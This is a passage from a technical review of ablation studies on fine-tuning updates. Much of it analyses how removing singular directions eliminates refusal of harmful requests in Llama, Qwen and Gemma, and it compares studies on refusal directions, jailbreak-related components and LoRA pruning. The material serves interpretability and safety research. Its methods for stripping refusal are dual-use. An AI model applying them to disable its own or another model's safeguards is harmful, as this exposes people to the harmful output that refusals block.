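The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction before scaling to length 1. If the average column dominates the matrix, u₁ must lie close to the refusal direction unless the base model already separates harmful from harmless prompts strongly along some other direction. The cosines of 0.77 and 0.86 therefore don't show that the singular value decomposition found the refusal direction independently. Qwen's lower value might mean that its base model already separates the prompts more strongly or, as Nakamura suggests, that refusal is less concentrated in Qwen.

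Low effective rank also occurs outside refusal. On Llama, matrices built from English and French sentences, or from questions and statements, had effective ranks of roughly 32 to 35, compared with 12 for the harmful requests. Nakamura concludes that only ablation can connect the rank to behaviour.

### Refusals after ablation

For the main ablations, Nakamura used the template-matched matrix in all three families, so u₁ is mostly the shared shift. Before any ablation, Llama refused 97 of the 100 requests, and Qwen's refusal rate was 0.96. Nakamura first removed one direction at a time from Llama, which then refused 84 requests without u₁, 99 without u₂, and 94 without each of u₃, u₄ and u₅. Nakamura then removed the top k directions together. The table also gives the random control for Llama and the same cumulative test on Llama's difference-in-differences matrix.

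| k | Llama, top k | Llama, random k | Llama, top k after subtracting harmless shift | Qwen, top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On Gemma, u₁ has the largest singular value and also the largest possible effect on refusal. Removing it alone took the refusal rate to 0.00, while removing a random direction left it at 0.99.

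Llama's curve falls, rises at k = 5, and then drops sharply. Nakamura concludes from these figures that u₂ is inert, although it ranks second by singular value, and that removing more directions can bring refusals back. When Nakamura ablated a wider band of layers, refusals fell to zero by k = 20.

Qwen's refusal rate never rises as k increases, and Nakamura describes its singular-value order as closer to the causal order than Llama's. A curve that never rises is weak evidence for that, because it requires only that no step restores refusals. Removing u₁ reduced Qwen's refusals by 4, which is within the range of chance (p ≈ 0.23). By the standard that makes u₂ inert on Llama, u₁ is therefore inert on Qwen, even though it holds over 80% of the squared size in most of the ablated layers. Removing the next two directions reduced refusals by an average of 19 each, and removing the two after those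 reduced them by an average of 15 each.

### How strong is the evidence for a rebound?

Between k = 3 and k = 5, Llama's refusals rose from 80 to 92. The usual test for two independent proportions divides the difference by its standard error under a common rate of 0.86:

z = 0.12 / √(0.86 × 0.14 × 2/100) ≈ 2.4

This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.015. But the curve has five steps between neighbouring values of k, and a rise could have appeared at any of them. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by five, giving about 0.07, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

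That test treats the two sets of replies as independent, although the prompts were the same. A paired test would use only the prompts whose outcome changed. If c prompts went from refusal to compliance between k = 3 and k = 5, then c + 12 went the other way, and c is at most 8 because only 8 replies at k = 5 were not refusals. An exact sign test gives p = 0.0005 if c = 0 and p = 0.036 if c = 8. The rebound remains significant after correction for five comparisons if c is 3 or less, but finding c requires per-prompt data, not just refusal rates. Nakamura has released 50 replies from each condition, which would allow a partial test if they cover the same prompts.

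The table also shows refusals on Llama rising between k = 3 and k = 5, from 69 to 79, with the harmless shift subtracted. This rise is weak evidence by itself (p ≈ 0.11), and it isn't independent, since the model and prompts are the same and the directions probably overlap. Still, a second rise in the same place makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. In the random control, however, the refusal rate rose from 0.87 at k = 20 to 0.95 at k = 50, so an increase of 8 percentage points can occur even when the removed directions have no special relation to refusal.

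Perhaps the simplest alternative is that the curve starts flat, with a true rate of about 86% at k = 1, 3 and 5. A chi-squared test of that hypothesis gives p ≈ 0.05, so it is barely consistent with the data. These figures make a real rebound only somewhat more plausible than a flat start.

Either way, the refusal rate at k = 5 is indistinguishable from the random control's 0.93. This is odd, because removing u₁ alone reduced refusals by 13. Nakamura suggests redundancy among the directions as one explanation.

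### What "inert" means with 100 prompts

Llama refused 99 requests with u₂ removed and 97 with it intact. The 95% interval for the change, again treating the two runs as independent, is from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 7. A large effect is unlikely, but a small one could go unnoticed. The count also doesn't capture changes that leave the reply a refusal. If Llama refuses most of these requests by a wide margin, removing u₂ could narrow that margin on every prompt without changing any outcome.

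u₂ doesn't stand out from its neighbours either. Removing u₃, u₄ or u₅ alone leaves 94 refusals, which is also compatible with no effect (p ≈ 0.31 for each). Of the first five directions, only u₁ has a detectable effect alone, and it is first in both rankings. The causal order of the other four can't be determined from these data.

Although u₂ ranks second, it holds at most 20% of the squared size in the ablated layers, because u₁ holds at least 80%. It probably holds far less, since reaching 90% takes between four and five directions on average.

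Directions further down the list give better evidence that the two orders differ on Llama. Refusals fell by 56 when k rose from 10 to 20, far too many for chance, compared with 9 in the random control. Directions 11 to 20 probably hold only a few per cent of the squared size, yet removing them had about four times the effect of removing u₁. The two effects aren't fully comparable, because the first ten directions were already gone when the next ten were removed. Still, a researcher who stopped at the directions holding 90% of the squared size would have missed most of what refusal depends on.

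The preprint reports 0.84 for removing u₁ alone and 0.85 for removing the top k directions with k = 1. These are the same operation, so the small difference gives a sense of the noise.

### Counting refusals by keyword

Because a reply can contain "I cannot" and still go on to help, Nakamura checked the keyword count by having a language model judge 150 of Llama's replies, 50 each from the unablated model and the models ablated at k = 3 and k = 5. The preprint reports 100% agreement between the two. But it also describes seven replies that contained a refusal phrase and that the judge classed as compliance because they went on to list the steps of an attack. If the keyword count included those seven as refusals, agreement was 143 out of 150, or 95%.

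The size of the rebound depends on which condition the seven misclassified replies came from. At a refusal rate of 0.92, about 46 of the 50 replies from k = 5 would count as refusals. If all seven came from k = 5, the corrected rate would be 39 out of 50, or 0.78, and the rebound would disappear. If they all came from k = 3, the rebound would be larger.

Keyword matching can also err in the opposite direction, because a meaningless reply contains no refusal phrase and counts as compliance. The judge scored no replies from k = 10 or above, where Llama's refusals collapse, and none at all from Gemma or Qwen. The random controls don't rule out general damage here, since they don't match the amount removed.

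### A small network with a known rule

Nakamura also trained small networks in which the "safety" rule was known exactly. Each had three layers, 128 hidden units and 20 random inputs, and learned to output 1 when X₄X₅ − X₆X₇ was positive and 0 otherwise. The safety rule overrode this and required a 0 whenever X₁, X₂ and X₃ all exceeded 1. Nakamura defined compliance as the fraction of inputs from that region that produced a 0.

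In the fully fine-tuned version, Nakamura projected out the top r directions of the activation-difference matrix at the last hidden layer, and averaged over three training runs:

| r | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

This curve also rises and falls, with increases at r = 1 and r = 20. Neither increase means much, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation between runs reached 0.30 among related networks in the same experiment.

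Those related networks were trained with an extra term that spread the activation difference over more directions. With a mild version of the term, removing 80 of the 128 dimensions raised compliance from 0.86 to 1.00. With a strong version, compliance rose from 0.71 to 0.93 at r = 10 and then fell to 0.10 at r = 40. The two networks had almost the same effective rank, so effective rank didn't predict how they would respond to ablation.

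The compliance score makes all of these curves hard to interpret, because a damaged network that outputs 0 for every input scores 1.00, the same as a network whose safety rule is intact. If ablation removed only the safety rule, the network would return to its original task, for which half of the correct answers are 0, and compliance would be near 0.5. A score of 0.07 means that the network outputs 1 for almost every input, which suggests general damage rather than removal of the safety rule alone.

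### Related experiments on the same families

No independent replication of Nakamura's ablations seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest comparison is *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which ablated single directions in six chat models, including Nakamura's three. It decomposed a different matrix, the aligned model's centred activations on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and removed each direction at only one layer. It also tested the refusal direction, a random direction, and a direction along which the aligned model's activations vary much more than the base model's.

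At least one of these directions detectably reduced refusals in four of the six models. The most effective was the direction of largest variance on Llama and the refusal direction on Qwen. Lee and colleagues conclude, as Nakamura does, that a direction's variance doesn't determine its effect on behaviour. They also found that the aligned model's principal component closest to the refusal direction was the first on Gemma (cosine 0.64) and Qwen (0.33), but the third on Llama (0.30). That fits Nakamura's finding that one direction was enough on Gemma but not on Llama.

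The ablation results agree less well. Removing the refusal direction at one layer left Gemma refusing 92% of requests, compared with 96% when a random direction was removed, whereas removing Nakamura's u₁ reduced its refusals to zero. Ablating one layer rather than a band could explain this, since later layers can write the direction back. The random-direction baselines also differ, with Llama refusing 14% of requests in this experiment and 97% in Nakamura's.

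An earlier study, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), avoids two of Nakamura's difficulties by design. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training and compared its activations before and after, so both versions were chat models already trained with the template. They then fitted a linear map with a constant term, Wx + b, from the old activations to the new ones, and decomposed W − I. The constant term can absorb a shift common to all prompts, so less of that shift is left to dominate the top direction.

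Pan and colleagues found that their top component in the later layers predicted with high accuracy whether the model would refuse. Smaller components responded to narrower features of a prompt, such as fictional framing or role-play. They link the sixth component at layer 14 to recognising PAIR, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, and they ablated it to test that link. Their training data consisted largely of jailbreaks, so these components may reflect that choice. A direction that has no detectable effect on plain harmful requests might still matter for disguised ones.

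## Why removing more directions can restore a behaviour

In the three-direction example, the components contribute 0, −1.2 and +1.8 to the score B. If the base weights contribute nothing, B starts at 0.6. Removing the components in order of singular value gives this cumulative curve:

| Components removed | None | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |

The score triples at the second step because component 2 had been lowering it. The example is linear, so opposing contributions are enough to produce a rebound.

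In a linear model, removing a component changes B by the same amount regardless of which others have already been removed, so removing component 2 alone from the intact model also raises B by 1.2. Researchers can test a rebound in a real model the same way, by removing only the direction whose removal caused it. If that direction was opposing the behaviour, removing it alone should also strengthen the behaviour. If it doesn't, and the score had room to rise, the effects of the directions don't add up linearly.

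### Interactions and the order of removal

Let D(S) be the fall in B after removing the set of directions S from the intact model. For two directions,

D({i, j}) = D({i}) + D({j}) + I(i, j)

The interaction term I(i, j) is the effect of removing both directions minus the sum of their single effects. Removing j after i lowers B by D({j}) + I(i, j), so if j has no effect alone and I(i, j) is negative, removing j raises B. In the reverse order, the interaction term changes the step for i instead. Both orders end at the same value of B, but the curves can differ before that point. Three directions have three pairwise terms and one three-way term.

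Suppose a model refuses a request if direction a is present, or if b is present and c is absent. Here b is a backup for a, and c suppresses the backup.

| Order of removal | Intact | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | refuses | complies | refuses | complies |
| a, b, c | refuses | complies | complies | complies |
| c, a, b | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies |

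Of the six possible orders, only the first in the table has a rebound. Single ablations do not reveal it, because removing b or c alone changes nothing. If refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0, the rebound comes from the interaction I(a, c) = −1. Testing for an interaction therefore means removing the suspected directions separately and together, then comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

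### Averaging over removal orders

Singular-value order is only one of n! ways to remove n directions. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a direction's effect over all of them:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [D(S ∪ {i}) − D(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the effect of removing everything. In the linear example they equal the contributions, 0, −1.2 and +1.8. In the refusal example they are 5/6 for a, 1/3 for b and −1/6 for c.

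Computing exact values requires measuring the behaviour after every possible combination of removals. This takes 32 measurements for 5 directions (counting the intact model), 65,536 for the 16 components of a rank-16 LoRA adapter, and over a million for 20 directions. Sampling random removal orders takes fewer measurements. Each order requires one ablation per direction, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of orders.

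Averaging can hide the effect a researcher wants to explain. Removing c has no effect in five orders and restores refusal completely in the sixth, but its value of −1/6 suggests that c weakly suppresses refusal. A direction could even have a Shapley value of zero because its large positive and negative effects cancel. The formula also splits each interaction equally among the directions involved, so the values alone don't show which directions interact.

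Many of the orders also involve models that lack nearly all of the directions, and these models may behave differently from the intact one. A Shapley value is a reasonable way to rank directions without relying on one arbitrary order, but explaining a particular rebound requires the individual effects that were averaged.

### Redundant refusal directions

If two directions are redundant, meaning either alone can produce the behaviour, the cumulative curve stays flat until both are removed and then drops. Redundancy alone can't cause a rise, because removing a source of refusal can't by itself increase refusal. In the example above, the rebound depended on the suppressor c as well as the backup b.

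Nakamura suggests that redundancy may explain the Llama results, while noting that the single ablations don't exclude other explanations. To support the redundancy explanation, Nakamura cites work on multiple refusal directions by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025). In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They optimised each direction so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely and deleting it would make the model answer harmful requests. They also penalised changes in the model's replies to harmless requests.

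They then searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for cones in which every direction has both properties. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive. They report finding cones of several dimensions, which contradicts the idea that one direction alone controls refusal.

However, deleting any one direction in such a cone is supposed to stop the model refusing. If the directions were backups for each other, the model should still refuse after one is deleted. The cones therefore show that many directions can control refusal, but they are weak evidence that redundancy causes Llama's curve.

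Wollschläger and colleagues also show that deleting one of two perpendicular directions can change what later layers compute along the other. They propose a stricter criterion than perpendicularity, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected, and they report several refusal directions that meet it. Singular directions are perpendicular by construction, but this does not guarantee that the effect of ablating several together equals the sum of their separate effects.

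### Compensation by later layers

Interactions can also involve parts of the network that the researcher did not change. McGrath and colleagues gave an early account of this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers (the blocks that process each token position separately) lowered the score of the most likely next token. The compensation appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and might have taught the network to work with missing parts.

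In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much models compensate for the removal of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

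Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found self-repair for many of the late heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Partial repair only shrinks the drop caused by ablation, so a rise requires repair that exceeds the head's original effect. They saw this on some individual tokens.

They identified two mechanisms. Deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. They estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure a rough indication. The other mechanism is "anti-erasure". Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Deleting the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. If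 the neuron had subtracted 1.3x, the deletion would have raised the logit by 0.3x.

Holding the later components at their original values during ablation tests for compensation, because any rise that depends on their response should then disappear. Rushing and Nanda suggest also freezing the normalisation and avoiding replacement with zero, since replacement with zero changes the length of the residual stream most. They also warn that ablation can put a network into internal states that no input would produce, so apparent repair may be a side effect of the intervention.

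### Counterweights

A single deletion can't show whether a later component switches on when a signal is missing or was opposing that signal all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) separated these possibilities in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by removing a signal in graded amounts. They gave four instruction-tuned models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact. They measured the verdict margin, the gap between the logits for the correct and incorrect verdicts.

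In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons. Swapping the core's activations with those from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57% of the margin. They then varied the size of the swap. If m is the midpoint of a core neuron's two activations and Δ is the other statement's activation minus its own, they set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The dose λ is +1 in the intact model, 0 when the activation no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 after a full swap. An ordinary ablation also produces some value of λ, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one statement and 1 on the other, replacing the 3 with zero gives λ = −2, which goes beyond a full swap. If the activations are 3 and −3, replacing the 3 with zero gives λ = 0.

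At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later direction r contributed to the verdict. They replaced r's activation with its value on the other statement, computed with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contribution came close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that remains when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is the coupling to the core. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution becomes more favourable to the verdict as the core weakens. A direction with positive γ is a relay, whose contribution falls as the core's contribution falls.

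One neuron in the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the neutral dose and −0.63 after the full swap. The measured values were about −2.87 in the intact model and −0.50 after the full swap. The neuron already worked against the correct verdict in the intact model, and weakening the core reduced this effect.

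Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most of the directions were single neurons, and some were singular directions of whole weight matrices. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variance at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. The coupling also tended to be stronger when a direction's input weights more closely matched the core's output (rank correlation 0.73), which supports the claim that the coupling is a standing feature of the network.

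Disabling r lowers the margin by E(1) in the intact model and by E(0) once the core is neutral, so in the notation used above, I(core, r) = E(0) − E(1) = −γ. This is approximate because the value substituted for r also changes with the dose. Disabling the Qwen neuron would raise the margin by 2.95 with the core intact and by 1.79 with the core neutral. Removing a counterweight can therefore raise a cumulative curve for the same reason that removing component 2 did, and the size of the rise depends on what has already been removed.

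Disrupting the core more strongly never restored the whole behaviour in these experiments. The total margin fell at every step in all four models. In Llama, it fell from 7.8 with the core intact to 3.7 at the full swap, then to −1.4, −6.8 and −12.3 at three increasingly large overdoses. Counterweights slowed the loss of the verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that, at low doses, disturbing two cores together moved the later directions by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Their Mistral results fit this, but on Gemma the average response to a full swap was 0.43 for both cores together, slightly less than the sum of 0.34 and 0.13 for each alone.

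The straight line is also an approximation. At the intermediate doses, a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, measured in units of the standard error. Beyond the full swap, most responses level off. The study covers one task and one answer token, and the authors chose directions whose vocabulary related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. A smaller check on GPT-2 Small used a different task, working out which person a sentence refers to. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights.

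Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains the noise in earlier work, since a standard ablation gives every prompt a different dose. That is plausible, but they tested it on tasks with matched pairs, not on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they audited, though they say this check doesn't carry over to deletions, which shrink the residual stream more than swaps do. The base versions of all four models showed the same responses, which may be the more important result for fine-tuning. It means that parts of the network that fine-tuning didn't create could counteract a component of ΔW.

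### Thresholds, damage and noise

The number of refusals can rise even when the average tendency to refuse falls. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score is above zero, and three prompts have scores of 6, −0.5 and −0.5. If an ablation changes these scores to 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the number of refusals rises from one to three, while the mean score falls from 1.67 to 1. If a threshold causes the rebound in this way, the average log-odds of refusal should not rebound with the count. Recording the log-odds and whether the model refuses for each prompt would test this.

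General damage to a model raises a measured behaviour when the broken output happens to count as that behaviour, as a constant output of 0 did in Nakamura's small network. A damaged chat model might refuse everything. Harmless requests can distinguish this from real recovery, because a model that has recovered its original behaviour should still answer them. Wollschläger and colleagues built a similar check into their optimisation, and also measured side effects on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the usual refusal direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8 and ablating their optimised direction lowered it to 56.7, so removing even one direction can affect more than refusal.

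If a rebound is due to sampling noise, it should shrink or vanish on new prompts. Repeating the run on the same prompts is a weak test, because Nakamura's models always chose the most probable token. A study that tested only this comparison would need about 130 new prompts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 80% to 92%, and about 610 for a rise from 80% to 86%.

### What the Llama data can exclude

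Nakamura's appendix attributes the rebound at k = 5 to removing u₁ together with the inert u₂ and a weak direction. But the ablation at k = 3 had already removed u₁, u₂ and the weak u₃, and it left fewer refusals than the ablation at k = 1. If the rise is real, it must come from also removing u₄, u₅ or both. The published curve has no point at k = 4, so it can't show which.

Adding up the effects of removing each direction alone predicts the combined effect poorly. Removing u₄ alone reduced refusals by 3, as did removing u₅ alone, so addition predicts a fall of 6 between k = 3 and k = 5, but refusals rose by 12. If the runs are treated as independent, this gap of 18 has a standard error of about 6.8 (p ≈ 0.008, or 0.04 after correcting for the five steps of the curve).

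This doesn't rule out opposing contributions to an underlying score with a threshold, because the intact model already refused 97 of the 100 requests. Removing only a direction that opposed refusal could add at most three refusals, but removing it after refusals had dropped to 80 could add many. On the log-odds scale, where this ceiling matters less, the same comparison gives p ≈ 0.07 before any correction, though the approximation is crude with so few compliant replies.

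Redundancy alone could explain why refusals persisted until k = 10 and then collapsed, but it can't explain the rise. Redundancy combined with a suppressed backup fits the whole curve, but so many arrangements of backups and suppressors are possible that the fit is weak evidence for any of them.

The counterweight pattern doesn't obviously match either. Counterweights oppose a behaviour most strongly while the core is intact, whereas u₄ and u₅ seem to oppose refusal only after the first three directions are removed. Under the dose law, that would require a relay with a negative "own" term. The ceiling could again be hiding opposition in the intact model, and the data don't include measurements of later components, so compensation elsewhere in the network remains possible.

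Damage that produces meaningless text is unlikely to have caused the rise, because it would lower the keyword count. The damage could still have made the model refuse everything, since the reported ablations used only harmful requests and so can't show whether it also refuses harmless ones. The data also can't rule out noise or the keyword-scoring problem.

Testing the interactions directly would take fairly little compute. Nakamura reports refusal rates for 8 of the 32 possible combinations of the first five directions, counting the intact model. Measuring the other 24 on the same 100 prompts would take 2,400 short replies, and would give every interaction term and exact Shapley values for those five directions, subject to sampling error.

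## Neutral and harmful components in low-rank adapters

A rank-16 LoRA adapter has so few singular components in each weight matrix that researchers can remove, keep or rescale each one in turn. Most of these experiments act on ΔW itself, unlike the refusal ablations, and mainly measure performance on the task the adapter learned. A component is neutral by this measure if removing it leaves the score unchanged, and harmful if removing it raises the score.

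### Removing components from a trained adapter

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReGRA*, trained a rank-16 adapter and then truncated it to its top k components without further training. The model scored highest with k = 3, and keeping more components lowered its score. Because the researchers found the best k by comparing scores, some of the advantage of k = 3 may be due to chance.

They also removed one component at a time from rank-16 adapters for two open-weight models. They tested Llama-3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, and on MBPP+, which checks the same problems with stricter tests. They tested Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. Removing the first component lowered the score by 3.97 points on both MBPP and MBPP+, and by 8.03 points on mathematics. Most of the other components had a much smaller effect when removed, and removing some of them slightly raised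 the score.

The largest component was therefore also the most important in all three tests. Further down the list, size stops being a good guide to usefulness. But the evidence that any single component is harmful is weak. MBPP+ has 378 problems, so the drop of 3.97 points is 15 problems, and a slight improvement could be only one or two. The truncation result is better evidence of harm, because removing thirteen components at once lets small effects add up.

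The adapters change the query, key and value matrices in every layer, which makes 96 matrices in Llama-3-8B. "Removing component 5" appears to mean removing the fifth component from all of them. If so, the gain from removing harmful components in some layers could offset the loss from removing useful ones in others, and an unchanged score would not show that all 96 components are neutral.

Even so, the adapter might not have learned as much with a lower rank. Standard rank-16 adapters had higher average scores than rank-8 adapters in every comparison Li and colleagues report, including 67.98% against 65.87% on MBPP. Extra components may help during training even if some are useless by the end.

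### Testing components alone

Li and colleagues propose a two-stage training method. They first train a rank-8 adapter and freeze it. They then compute the gradient of the training loss, subtract the part that lies within the first adapter's singular directions on both the input and output sides, and use the remainder to initialise a second rank-8 adapter. While the second adapter trains, a penalty discourages overlap with the first.

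To test what the second adapter contributed on Llama-3-8B, the experiment kept the whole first adapter and only one of the second adapter's eight components in each matrix. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with the first adapter alone.

| Kept from the second adapter | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Component 3 | +2.91 | +0.79 to +1.85 |
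| Component 4 | +1.27 | +0.79 to +1.85 |
| Component 6 | +0.56 | 0 |
| Any one of the other five | small decrease | +0.79 to +1.85 |
| All eight | +1.27 | +2.65 |

On mathematics, component 3 alone raised the score by more than twice as much as the full second adapter did. The two components with larger singular values each lowered the score when tested alone.

The components' separate effects don't add up to the effect of the full update. On MBPP+, seven of the eight components produced gains when tested separately, and these sum to at least 25 problems, but all eight together gained only 10. Much of the difference comes from components solving the same problems. Only five problems that the first adapter had failed were solved by exactly one component, and three components accounted for all five.

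Some gains also required several components. The full second adapter solved 15 MBPP+ problems that the first adapter had failed, including six that no single component solved. The net gain was 10, so the full adapter must also have failed five problems that the first adapter had solved.

There was much more of this turnover on mathematics, which shows how a component can change hundreds of answers and still look neutral on a benchmark average. Of roughly 4,100 problems, the full second adapter solved 391 that the first had failed, but the average rose by only 1.27 points. The second adapter therefore probably also failed more than 300 problems that the first had solved.

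Because so many answers change, the choice of test questions alone gives the difference in averages a standard error of about 0.8 points, assuming the changes are spread evenly over the six benchmarks. The full adapter's gain of 1.27 points is less than two standard errors from zero. Component 3 scores 1.64 points higher than the full adapter, or about two standard errors if a similar number of answers differ between them. But it is also the best of eight components, which makes a lead this large more likely by chance. The result suggests that one component can outperform the full update, but it comes from one training seed, and confirming it would require repeating the experiment with other seeds.

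Li and colleagues point out that testing a component alone doesn't measure its contribution within the full update. A Shapley value averages a component's contribution over all the orders in which components can be removed. Testing component i alone covers only the orders in which it is removed last, and removing only component i covers only those in which it is removed first.

### Reweighting the singular values

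Removing a component sets its singular value to zero, but the component could also be useful at a different size. Tian and colleagues tested whether changing the singular values could improve a finished adapter without more training. They trained rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then edited the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. They kept the singular directions fixed, so each edit changed only 1,024 numbers in Llama's adapter and 1,152 in Qwen's.

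To choose the edits, they used 128 calibration examples to estimate gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ, the derivative of the loss with respect to σₖ. They compared four rules:

- Hard selection averages |gₖ| over the examples, then increases the singular values with the highest scores and reduces those with the lowest.
- Smooth selection uses the same scores but replaces the cut-offs with a gradual curve.
- The signed rule increases σₖ if that should lower the loss and reduces it if that should raise the loss.
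- The random control changes as many singular values as hard selection does, by the same factors, but chooses them at random.

By default, they rescaled the edited singular values to keep their sum the same. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (Python programming), IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

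| Model and benchmark | Unedited | Random | Smooth | Hard | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama, IFEval | 30.5 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 48.8 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
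| Qwen, IFEval | 59.0 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

The signed rule produced the largest gains, 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA with Llama and 2.4 points on HumanEval with Qwen. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is about four more problems solved. The rule also produced the worst result, cutting Qwen's IFEval score from 59.0% to 17.3%.

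Tian and colleagues report that the best rule improved seven of the eight adapters, but they chose the best of four rules separately for each adapter, using the test scores. The seven also include Qwen on IFEval, where only the random control improved the score.

The random control beat the unedited adapter in five cases and tied in one. No gradient-based rule beat the unedited adapter in more than four. The fairest comparison for the random control is hard selection, because both make the same number of changes of the same sizes. The random control won four of these comparisons, tied two and lost two. If the gradient were a good guide to the most useful components, hard selection should have done clearly better. The random control's gains never exceed 0.7 points and may well be noise, so they are weak evidence that random edits help. But they show that a similar gain from a gradient-based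 rule is no evidence that the rule selected the right components.

A more basic problem with hard selection is that it ignores the sign of gₖ. When gₖ is positive, increasing σₖ raises the loss, yet the rule still increases σₖ if |gₖ| is large. Because the score averages absolute values, it can also be high for a component whose derivatives average to zero across examples. The score also omits σₖ, the other factor in a component's contribution.

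The signed rule avoids the first of these problems. Its result on CommonsenseQA is also harder to dismiss, since it gained 4.4 points while the random control gained 0.3. The training and test questions for this benchmark come from the same dataset, which probably makes the loss a better guide to the score. But the random control copies hard selection's changes, so it doesn't match the size of the signed rule's changes. A stricter control would shuffle the signed rule's scaling factors among the components of each matrix and average the scores over several shuffles.

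Qwen's collapse on IFEval shows how much the singular values can matter even when the directions stay the same. Tian and colleagues suggest that lowering the calibration loss conflicted with following strict formatting instructions. The edits changed over a thousand singular values together, so they may also have been too large for the linear estimate to hold. When Tian and colleagues removed the constraint on the sum, the score fell further, to 1.7%.

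### Pruning by size or by gradient

Some years earlier, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had compared size with gradients as ways to rank an update's components. In *AdaLoRA* (2023), they used such rankings to prune components during training. They wrote the update as ΔW = PΛQ, where Λ is diagonal, and added a penalty that keeps the columns of P and the rows of Q close to perpendicular unit vectors, so that the entries of Λ behave approximately like singular values. Training starts with about 1.5 times the intended number of components and gradually sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero, though a pruned component can return.

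They compared three scores. The simplest is the size of the component's entry in Λ, which they argued cannot properly measure the component's contribution to performance. The second uses sensitivity, |w·∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L would change if a parameter w became zero. A component's score is the sensitivity of its entry in Λ plus the average sensitivity of the entries in each of its two vectors. The third score smooths the sensitivities over training steps and multiplies them by a measure of how much they fluctuate.

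The table gives the percentage accuracy of DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The headings give the number of trainable parameters as a percentage of the number in full fine-tuning.

| Score | SST-2, 0.08% | SST-2, 0.16% | SST-2, 0.65% | RTE, 0.08% | RTE, 0.16% | RTE, 0.65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
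| Size | 95.41 | 95.41 | 95.87 | 87.00 | 86.28 | 88.00 |
| Sensitivity | 94.61 | 95.30 | 95.64 | 87.36 | 87.71 | 88.10 |
| Smoothed sensitivity × fluctuation | 95.52 | 95.80 | 96.10 | 87.36 | 87.73 | 88.09 |

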